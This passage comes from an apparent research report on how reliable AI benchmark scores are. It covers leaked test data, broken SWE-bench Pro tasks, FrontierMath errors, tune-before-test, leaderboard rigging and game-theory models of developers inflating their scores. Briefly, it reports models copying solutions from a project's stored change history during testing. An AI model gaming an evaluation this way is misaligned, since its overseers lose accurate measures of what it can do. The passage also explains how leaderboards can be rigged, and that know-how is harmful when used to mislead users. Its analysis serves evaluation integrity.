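- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another fix and quoted a comment in the code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, reproduced details of the description and the exact lines of code that had changed.

This shows that models from three developers were trained on some of the material. But OpenAI did not publish the share of problems affected, so the formula above can't convert the finding into a number of points. The finding is also not evidence of cheating, because the fixes are part of widely used public software, and a developer that trains on ordinary code will include them even if it never uses the benchmark.

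### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, as the replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The same questioning method had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes others making the same switch.

The recommendation lasted less than five months. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied the solution from the project's stored history of changes. This inflates the score as contamination does, but it is a different problem because the models found the answer during the test, not in training. A tester can detect the copying by reading the logs and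 prevent it by removing the history.

On July 8, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Most of the flaws lower scores, as in SWE-bench Verified, but some tests were so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there.

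If the broken tasks other than those with incomplete tests had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 77%. The best score was 80.3%, so some of them must be passable. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether a model passed them by a lucky guess, by copying or from memory.

OpenAI had some interest in dropping the test. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' index, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction came the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. When Artificial Analysis replaced the test with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. But the benchmark's problems were real. Artificial Analysis had acted before OpenAI did, and outside auditors who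 reviewed the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

Keeping questions private reduces leaks but does nothing about wrong answers. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, and expert mathematicians reviewed them. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

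Human review raised the number further. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of the original 350, which is the 42% mentioned earlier and about eight times the first estimate. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore made models look worse at mathematics than they were.

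Wrong answers in a private answer key could help detect leaks. A model that trained on the key may repeat its mistakes, while a model that solves those problems correctly will disagree with the key. This check would be useful for FrontierMath because OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems.

### Tune-before-test

None of these methods measures training on the test task very well. Tune-before-test, also called train-before-test, compensates for it rather than detecting it. The tester gives every model the same additional training for the benchmark, using separate practice questions, and then runs the test. Models already trained for the task gain little from this, while the others catch up.

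Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried it on 56 base models. They first estimated how much better newer models did than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, using the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. The slope α measures how fast accuracy rises after that point, and ε is random error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead.

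That lead was about 7 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. After the researchers trained all the models on the same practice material, it shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

To check the explanation, the researchers gave the practice material only to a group of older models. These models scored about 9 and 22 points higher than the same models without it, but the leads disappeared after both groups received further training. In another experiment, newer models had no significant lead on the tests ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format, but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. Because the questions were the same, practice with the format is a more likely explanation for the change than memorization.

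*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tests whether the procedure also makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. The paper ranks 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without the extra training, and compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs of models on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

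Rankings can become more consistent without becoming more correct, because the extra training might remove real differences that matter to users, such as how well a model follows instructions without preparation. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still the right way to judge a model as released. They excluded six benchmarks for anomalies such as too many models failing to improve with training, so the method may work less well in general than on the 24 they kept.

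The procedure also has practical limits. The study only tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and each benchmark needed at least 1,000 practice questions, which many newer benchmarks don't have. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a variant that needs no separate practice set. It uses one example from the benchmark and then trains the model on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning. This made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, more similar.

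For closed models, an outsider can't run either version unless the developer allows additional training. Tune-before-test also doesn't remove contamination, because a model that has memorized the test answers will still be able to reproduce them after all the models have had the additional training. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) uses game theory to argue that the method could still discourage developers from preparing for particular tests.

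### How many datasets it takes to top a leaderboard

Many leaderboards combine scores from several datasets, so a developer may have to train a model on more than one of them to come first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many datasets this would take, assuming that a model gets a perfect score on any dataset it trains on and that its other scores stay the same.

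If the leaderboard uses a simple average, the developer should start with the datasets on which its model has the most to gain. It needs the smallest number k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ,

where the G's are the possible gains in descending order, m is the number of datasets and Δ is the gap to the leader's average. For example, a model that trails by 10 points on a 57-subject test needs 570 points in total. If it scores 40% on its weakest subjects, each of them offers 60 points, and training on ten is enough.

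Gordienko and colleagues worked this out for every model on two real leaderboards, one for MMLU's 57 subjects with 22 models and one for the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard with 4,507 models. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need under four ways of combining scores:

| Rule | MMLU (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
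| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it at least matches each rival on at least half of the datasets. Mean win rate ranks models by the share of models each one matches or beats on a dataset, averaged over all datasets. Mean win rate is the hardest rule to rig because a perfect score counts for no more than a narrow win, so a developer can't make up for many mediocre results with a few huge gains.

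The median model is far from first place, so it would have to train on more subjects than a serious contender would. Of the 22 models on the MMLU leaderboard, three (14%) could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when models are ranked by simple average, compared with one (5%) when they are ranked by mean win rate. The calculation assumes that a leak produces a perfect score. Real leaks rarely do, so developers would usually have to train on more datasets than it suggests.

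With mean win rate, adding or removing other models can change which of two models ranks higher. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project behind the MMLU leaderboard, switched from mean win rate to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

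## How to measure whether reporting is becoming less honest

A researcher can expose a problem with one model's scores by rerunning a test, reading its footnotes, looking for missing results or testing for leaked questions. To find a trend, the researcher has to apply the same check to comparable releases from different years.

### Why a list of scandals isn't a trend

Cases like Meta's customized Llama 4 and OpenAI's edited table for GPT-6 Astra make it easy to believe that reporting is getting worse. But the number of cases that come to light depends on four things:

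exposed cases = releases × scores per release × share of scores that mislead × chance that an outsider notices.

Only the share of misleading scores measures honesty, and the other terms in the formula have been growing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' reports on 17 models released in 2022 and 74 released in 2024, though it favored prominent models, so these are not complete counts. More than a quarter of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in launch posts from 2025 were new that year. Scrutiny has grown too. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructs Artificial Analysis's test records from April 2024 to October 2026, which cover 785 model versions from 64 developers.

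If releases quadruple, scores per release rise by 50% and the chance of detection doubles, the number of scandals will rise twelvefold even if honesty doesn't change. The number can also fall without any improvement in honesty. When a model refuses test questions, as Claude Fable 5 did, outsiders can run fewer tests, so they find fewer problems.

### A measure for each part of honesty

Accuracy, representativeness and completeness need separate measures because one can improve while another gets worse. Researchers would calculate all three for every release that meets criteria chosen in advance, not just for releases that have attracted suspicion.

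| Measure | Part of honesty | Calculation for one release | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction gap | Accuracy | Self-reported score minus independent score on a fixed benchmark | Archived launch scores; independent runs with the stated settings |
| Headline-default difference | Representativeness | Score at the advertised settings minus score at the default settings | Two runs by the same tester; a record of the defaults at launch |
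| Share of settings disclosed | Representativeness | Settings stated, divided by settings that apply | Dated copies of posts, model cards and technical reports |
| Share of benchmarks dropped without explanation | Completeness | Unexplained omissions, divided by the previous release's benchmarks that are still useful | All launch documents for both releases; independent scores to judge saturation |

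To track the reproduction gap over time, the questions, the scoring and the independent tester's methods all have to stay the same. A composite index is unsuitable because its makeup can change. Artificial Analysis rescales its index whenever it revises the underlying benchmarks, which would cause jumps in the series unrelated to honesty. Even on a fixed benchmark, gaps shrink as models approach the maximum score, because a developer can't overstate a true score of 96% by more than 4 points. One solution is to add a harder benchmark early and run both for a year or so. Contamination needs a separate series, with new questions each year.

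*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a good design for measuring the difference between headline and default scores. It compares three successive releases of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, using the same harness, prompts and computing budgets. Its main tests all use high reasoning effort, so tracking honesty over time would also require running each model at its default setting. If the difference widens, developers could be advertising more extreme settings, or they could only have made the default use less compute. Researchers should therefore publish both scores as well as the difference.

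The share of settings disclosed can also mislead. Suppose a developer states four of the six settings that matter on a multiple-choice test, and a year later states six of the twelve that matter on an agentic one. Its share falls from 67% to 50% even though it disclosed more settings. Tracking a fixed list of core settings on the same benchmark, such as model version, reasoning effort, number of attempts, prompt and temperature, avoids this problem.

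Dropped benchmarks require the most judgment to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of the benchmarks it studied appeared in major releases from April 2025 to March 2026. BBQ, a test of social bias, is listed for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so a researcher would look for a reason. MMLU is listed for GPT-5.2 and the harder MMLU-Pro for GPT-5.4, which looks like an ordinary replacement. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. Saturation is a plausible reason, since several leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, but the paper warns that developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

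*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that the benchmarks developers report can change from one release to the next within a single model family. The share of unexplained omissions will therefore never be zero, and only a change in that share would be informative. Two people should classify each omission independently, using a definition of saturation set beforehand.

### How large a change the data could detect

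Suppose researchers measure the reproduction gap for n releases in one year and n in another, and the gaps within each year have a standard deviation of s. The smallest change in the mean gap that they would detect reliably is

(1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n).

Adding 0.84 to the usual 1.96 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. With 20 releases from each year and a chance error of 2.7 points per model, typical of Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison, this comes to

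2.8 × 2.7 × √(2/20) ≈ 2.4 points.

If developers had started to overstate their scores by an average of one more point, the study would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a one-point change reliably would take about 114 releases from each year, which is most of the 139 models of all kinds in Baack and colleagues' sample for 2025.

Reducing measurement error is more practical than adding models. If matching settings and repeating runs cut the error to 1 point, 20 releases a year would be enough to detect a change of 0.9 points.

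Real differences between models make a change in honesty harder to detect. On an agentic benchmark where harnesses give the true gaps a standard deviation of 5 points, s rises to about 5.7 and the smallest detectable change to 5 points. Releases from the same developer also tend to have similar gaps. If those gaps have a correlation of 0.5, 20 releases from five developers provide as much information as eight independent ones, and the smallest detectable change rises from 2.4 to 3.8 points. Following the same developers through both years recovers some of the lost precision if their habits are fairly stable.

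The measures based on shares need large samples too. To detect a rise in unexplained omissions from 20% to 30%, researchers would need to classify about 290 benchmarks from each year, or more if developers tend to drop several at once. A study that finds no significant change should publish its confidence interval, because it may have been too small to detect one.

### Three editions of the transparency index

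The best-known evidence of a decline comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* announced the 2025 result, but it includes a caveat to keep the "change in criteria in mind".

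In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) kept only 9 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. They deliberately made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

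The companies in the index changed as well. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22 points, while the nine companies scored in both years averaged 49. Wan and colleagues report the change for eight of those nine, which fell by about 6 points on average, compared with 17 points in the headline figure. Two of the eight, Anthropic and Mistral, had also stopped preparing their own reports for the index, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. The researchers' reports scored about half as much as the companies' own, partly because companies can publish new information in theirs. Among the other six, the average change was less than one point because large gains at IBM and Writer almost cancelled the losses.

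The five largest developers with scores in all three editions show a different pattern:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

All five companies' scores fell in the last year. Over the whole period their average barely moved, while the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 42 points to 15. The two most open companies became less open and the least open one became much more open, so the scores converged towards the middle. This convergence may be partly an effect of the new indicators, since a company that happened to do well on the original questions would probably do less well on a different set.

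Some of the regressions are real under any criteria. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral lost a point for open weights because its flagship model was now closed, which reflects a change in its product more than a change in its candor.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much companies disclose, not whether their scores are accurate. A company could publish an inflated score with all its code and prompts, or an accurate score with no details. Few of the indicators concern benchmark scores, and those few changed too much between editions to show a trend. Companies earned 62% of the available points on capabilities in the 2023 edition and 40% in the 2025 edition, which used four indicators. Of the 13 companies in 2025, 12 published capability evaluations, 7 listed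 the capabilities they had trained for, 2 released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their evaluations, and none disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests. Without the overlap indicator, which was new, the 2025 figure is 54%, and part of the remaining difference comes from a stricter definition of reproducibility.

### Reports on social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues followed reporting over a longer period. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models between 2018 and 2025, and scored each on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A report got 0 if it didn't mention a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Their quarterly figures give these yearly averages:

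| Year | Reports | All seven topics | Bias | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Environmental reporting collapsed, but there is still a decline without it, since the average for the other six topics fell from about 0.70 to 0.45. A changing mix of developers doesn't fully explain the decline either, because some developers began reporting less. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but only vaguely for its latest release, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

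This study also measures disclosure. The researchers state that they assessed whether developers reported an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. The study also covers topics on which developers have little to gain from publishing, whereas a high score in mathematics or coding is good advertising. Developers could easily disclose less about carbon emissions while reporting their coding scores just as accurately as before.

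The study contains some direct evidence of selective reporting. In one of ten interviews with model developers, a participant from a for-profit company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. This leaves their reporting incomplete, though one person's account isn't enough to tell how common the practice is.

### A third source that isn't one

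Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that by some analyses "reporting quality has declined over time". They cite the 2025 transparency index and the social-impact study, so their statement summarizes the evidence above and adds no third measurement. The sources also share authors. Kevin Klyman worked on both the index and the social-impact study, and the auditing paper's many authors include Anka Reuel, who helped lead the social-impact study, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the index.

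The cited sources only loosely match the sentence. Brundage and colleagues were discussing public reports on third-party audits, but Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations that developers ran jointly with organizations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Only a few of the index's 100 indicators concern outside evaluators. The sentence and its sources are about disclosure, not the accuracy of benchmark scores.

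*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training from one release to the next, also cites the index as evidence of the recent decline. It then cites Pepe and colleagues (2026), who examined the documentation of models in public repositories over time and found persistent gaps on datasets, bias and licensing. These gaps are concerning, but they don't show that documentation got worse.

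### Where reporting has improved

The first two editions of the transparency index used the same indicators, and every company scored in both disclosed something new between them. Companies that took part in 2024 published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was minor, such as confirmation that they had not used human labor to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

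IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 points in 2025, the highest in the index's history, and Writer's rose from 56 to 72, even though the criteria were stricter. IBM was one of the two companies that let outsiders reproduce their capability evaluations. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which may want more evidence than consumers do before they buy.

The average score for social-impact reporting also rose in the third quarter of 2025, to 0.66, its highest since early 2024. Scores for reporting on bias more than tripled from the previous quarter, to 1.09. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few thorough reports could account for the rise.

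Outside evaluators have also gained access and independence. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. Such access makes it harder for a developer to keep bad news private, but the report covered risks, not the benchmark scores that developers publish when they launch models.

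### Other explanations for a decline

Companies may disclose less for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so researchers can partly test them.

Companies most readily cite commercial secrecy as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic told the index's researchers that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. If secrecy is the cause, disclosure should fall most for data, computing power and model design. Companies might also withhold details of a valuable harness, but a competitor learns almost nothing from the temperature or the number of attempts, so secrecy would be a poor excuse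 for omitting those.

Agentic tests are harder to document than multiple-choice ones because the tools, time limits and grading software can all affect the score. A shift toward agentic tests would explain a fall in the average share of settings disclosed, but not a fall in the share disclosed for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test that is no harder to document than before.

Security is a good reason to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous, and Google also cites the risk that attackers might tamper with training data if they knew its sources. Brundage and colleagues accept such reasons but think they fall far short of explaining all the gaps. Security concerns should limit reporting on dangerous abilities but have little effect on reporting about mathematics.

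Finally, the average can fall even when no developer has changed its behavior. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of open-model downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Because these figures count downloads, they would also fall if users switched to developers that disclose less. Comparing each developer with its own earlier releases removes this effect, as long as the models are of the same kind.

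## When competition rewards inflated scores and when it does not

The available data can't settle whether competition has made self-reported scores less honest. Another approach is to work out when a developer gains from inflating a score. Suppose two equally good developers share a market worth 100. If both report honestly, each gets 50. If only one inflates its scores, it takes 10 from its rival. If both inflate, the effects cancel out and they split the market equally again. An inflater also faces an expected penalty, which is the probability of detection, q, times the loss it would suffer if caught, L. One developer's payoffs are then:

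| | Rival is honest | Rival inflates |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 50 | 40 |
| Inflate | 60 − qL | 50 − qL |

In either column, inflating adds 10 to a developer's payoff and subtracts an expected penalty of qL, so a developer gains by inflating whenever qL is below 10. With a 20% chance of losing 30, the expected penalty is 6, so both developers inflate and each ends up with an average of 44 instead of 50. With a 50% chance, the expected penalty is 15, and a developer that inflated alone would average only 45, so both stay honest and neither is penalized. Developers switch from inflating to honesty once the chance of detection passes one in three. Both would therefore be better off with an inspector who raised that chance from 20% to 40%, as long as the inspector cost each of them less than 6.

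The 10 in this example stands for everything a better score brings in. Gordienko and colleagues cite research in which leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but a good model would earn both a high rank and more customers even if nobody read leaderboards. Investors' money may matter as much as sales. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines the link between benchmarks and funding.

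Developers can also choose how much to inflate their scores. An appendix to *Gaperon* describes a game in which each developer chooses a level of contamination, c, between 0 and 1. The gain is m × (c − the average level among rivals), where m is how strongly scores respond to contamination. Any contamination lowers the developer's payoff by a fixed amount, plus an amount that rises with c because training aimed at benchmarks may weaken the model elsewhere. The probability of detection rises with c from 0 to 1, since a model trained only on benchmark data would be easy to spot. Because of the fixed deduction, a tiny amount of contamination is never worthwhile, so a developer either abstains or contaminates enough to make up for it.

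### How inflation could spread

In both games, the gain from inflating is the same whatever rivals do. Suppose a careful developer has a better reputation than its rival and would lose 60 if caught, while the rival would lose only 30. At a 20% chance of detection, the rival inflates and gets 54. The careful developer stays honest because it gets 40 that way and would get only 38 if it inflated too. Competition costs it money without changing its behavior. These games can explain why developers inflate, but not why careful ones would become less careful over time.

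One possible reason is that the penalty shrinks as inflation becomes common. Customers may come to see inflation as normal, and critics have to divide their attention among more cases. Suppose a developer expects a penalty of 15 if it inflates alone but 6 if both do. If both are honest, a developer that starts inflating drops from 50 to 45. If both inflate, one that returns to honesty drops from 44 to 40, so neither wants to switch in either case. A temporary shock, such as one launch under extreme pressure, could move both from honesty to inflation, and they would keep inflating after the pressure had passed.

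This is the downward convergence that critics of the industry worry about. It depends on an assumption about penalties that nobody has tested. If that assumption is right, exposing the first few cases matters more than exposing later ones.

### Lemons and unraveling

Two classical theories of markets in which sellers know more than buyers give opposite predictions. George Akerlof published one in 1970, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one. Suppose a good AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, while a lemon is worth 20 and costs almost nothing. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only the average value. If a quarter of the systems are lemons, buyers will pay 80, and good suppliers can stay in business. If half are lemons, buyers will pay only 60, so good suppliers leave and only lemons remain for sale.

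Benchmark scores could lose their value in the same way. If readers think half of all developers add 6 points, they should subtract 3 from every score. That correction is reasonable on average, but an honest developer whose model scores 80 then gets credit for only 77, while a developer that inflates the same score to 86 gets credit for 83.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued the opposite in 1981. Suppose five developers have run the same test and scored 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If none of them publishes, buyers assume each scored the average, 70. The developers with 90 and 80 can do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the average to 55, so the developer with 60 also publishes. Only the developer with the lowest score stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from that. Economists call this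 process unraveling. It needs no regulator, because each developer publishes in its own interest.

Unraveling requires that sellers can withhold results but not misstate them, that publishing costs nothing, and that buyers assume the worst about any result a seller withholds. None of these conditions holds reliably for benchmarks. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's score for the o3 preview because they had no access to the model. Running a test can be expensive. One ARC-AGI-3 run cost $26,098. Many readers never notice that a benchmark is missing.

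Above all, buyers must know that the seller has a result to hide, and nobody outside an AI company sees how many tests it ran. Suppose each of the five developers had only a 50% chance of having run the test. Silence could then mean a bad result or no result. Buyers who reason correctly will expect a score of about 66 from a silent developer, so the developers with 60 and 50 now gain by staying silent. The less likely buyers think a developer is to have run a test, the more bad results it can hide.

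Undisclosed testing of multiple variants also makes published scores hard to interpret. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that publishing the best of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena gains a developer about 10 rating points at the typical number of votes for a launch. If a single AI judge with a fixed prompt replaces the human voters, the gain is 41 points, because extra comparisons don't remove the errors that come from the judge and the prompt. A score needs no correction for this if the developer tested only one variant, but readers can't tell how much to subtract unless they know how many were tested.

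*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that unraveling is often incomplete in other markets too. When nutrition labels are voluntary, for example, makers of healthy food tend to use them and makers of unhealthy food often don't. Making the labels mandatory shifts demand, so buyers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabeled food.

### An experiment with buyers

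Erlei and colleagues also tested how people choose between AI systems when some are lemons. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could answer each question themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected unaided participants to be right about 55% of the time. Every correct decision earned 30 coins. The systems changed after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

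Some participants saw only the systems' names (no disclosure). Others also saw an accuracy label (partial disclosure). All good systems had a high label, but so did a third of the lemons, much like models with impressive benchmark scores that perform badly in use. If λ is the share of lemons, the probability that a system with a high label is good is

(1 − λ) / [(1 − λ) + λ/3].

The table shows how much the label should have helped and how much it did. The last column gives the extra earnings per ten-decision task, compared with no disclosure.

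| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random system is good (%) | Chance that a system with a high label is good (%) | Extra coins with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 88 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 40 | 67 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 25 | 8.0 (not significant) |

The label changed which systems participants picked but did not significantly change how often they used AI. With three lemons, the change in picks led to about one extra correct decision in ten. In the market with nine lemons, 30 participants also saw a rating of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty (full disclosure). They earned 91.4 more coins per task than participants without any information, equivalent to about three extra correct decisions. Even so, they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions.

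People relied on accuracy labels even though they knew that some lemons had high ones, so a developer can gain from a good label it doesn't deserve. Labels also became less useful as more of them were misleading, which gives honest sellers a reason to want the misleading ones removed.

However, the sellers were simulated and prices were fixed, so the experiment can't show whether good suppliers would leave the market, as Akerlof predicted. The participants also knew how often lemons had high labels, while buyers of real AI systems don't know how often scores are inflated.

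### A race that never settles

A developer can raise its score without reporting anything false, by training on the test task. Chen and colleagues model a leaderboard on which every developer has this option. Developer i's payoff is

Uᵢ = R(rank of vᵢ) − c(eᵢ), with vᵢ = v(θᵢ, Δ + eᵢ).

R is the reward for the model's rank, and vᵢ is its score. The score depends on the model's general capability, θᵢ, and on how much it has been trained for this benchmark. The developer chooses eᵢ, the amount of this training it does itself, at a cost of c(eᵢ). The organizer chooses Δ, the amount it gives every model under tune-before-test. On an ordinary leaderboard, Δ is zero.

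An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer could do better by changing only its own training. Suppose developer A's model would score 80 and developer B's 79 without special training. First place is worth 100, second place is worth 60, and training that raises a score by 2 points costs 10. B trains its model, takes first place and gains 40 at a cost of 10. A then trains its model to get ahead again. If A trains so much that B gives up, A has spent more than it needs to and can cut back, but then B can overtake it again.

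Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever overtaking costs little enough. In any stable outcome, the developer in last place gains nothing from training for the test, so it spends nothing on it. The developer above it then stays ahead without training, and so on up to first place. The only stable outcome is therefore that nobody trains for the test. That outcome is stable only if, for every pair of neighbors on the leaderboard, overtaking would cost at least as much as the higher rank is worth. Otherwise, there is no stable outcome.

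They also prove that any stable outcome ranks the models correctly. Suppose a weaker model were ahead. The better model would need less extra training to catch up than the weaker one needed to get ahead. If the lead is worth that training to the weaker model's developer, it is worth the smaller amount to the better model's developer, which would therefore overtake. But nobody trains for the test in a stable outcome, so the ranking is right only because no one has tried to change it. The theorem doesn't predict the ranking while developers are competing.

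Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome. This is plausible where models' scores are close and a higher rank is valuable, but they do not measure what a rank is worth on any real leaderboard. Their proof also covers only outcomes in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of training. It doesn't rule out a stable outcome in which developers vary the amount unpredictably, in which case a weaker model might sometimes rank first.

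### What 384,668 training steps means

Tune-before-test makes it harder to overtake other models through benchmark training, because the first hours of that training raise a score more than later hours do. The organizer gives every model those early gains, so a developer has to train longer for each further gain.

To estimate the size of this effect, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to. They recorded each model's scores over 3,000 steps of eight examples each and fitted a curve to them. They then used the curves to calculate how many more steps a model would need to overtake the next larger one. For example, after 500 steps of shared training, the 7-billion-parameter model would need another 5,890 steps to match the largest model's score of 91.0%.

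Without shared training, 18 extra steps, or 144 examples, were enough to change the ranking in at least one case. After 3,000 shared steps, the smallest number of extra steps that would change it was 384,668, or about 3 million examples. Nobody ran that many steps. The figure comes from extending curves fitted to 3,000 steps to about 128 times that length, so a small error in a curve's shape could change it enormously. The direction of the effect, that shared training makes the ranking harder to change, is much more certain than its size.

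A much shorter round of shared training might be enough. In another calculation, Chen and colleagues assume that a higher rank is worth 1,000 steps of training. For the pair of models hardest to stabilize, they estimate that about 4 shared steps would remove the incentive to overtake. By the same formula, a rank worth a million steps would take about 40. These are rough approximations, but they suggest that the amount of shared training the organizer would have to provide grows much more slowly than the prize.

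The models in the experiment are also easier to separate than real competitors, because each is at least twice the size of the next. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, the smaller models could not catch up however long they trained. Chen and colleagues point out that real rivals are closer together. This is a problem for the method as well as the experiment, because shared training can't create a gap between two models that are almost equally capable, and one can still overtake the other with little extra training.

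The analysis assumes that scores contain no chance error and that developers know how capable each other's models are. In practice, chance can make two models of similar ability swap ranks. The analysis also leaves out detection and penalties, and it lets developers raise scores only through more training. It therefore can't predict how tune-before-test would affect false reports, leaked answers or missing results.

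Competition can reach a stable outcome under a different payoff. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who try to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. A slightly better model wins slightly more often, so there is no sudden reward for edging past a rival, and a stable outcome exists if the returns on investment diminish fast enough. Developers in this model invest in real abilities such as mathematics or coding, so we can't infer from a stable outcome whether they would report their scores honestly.

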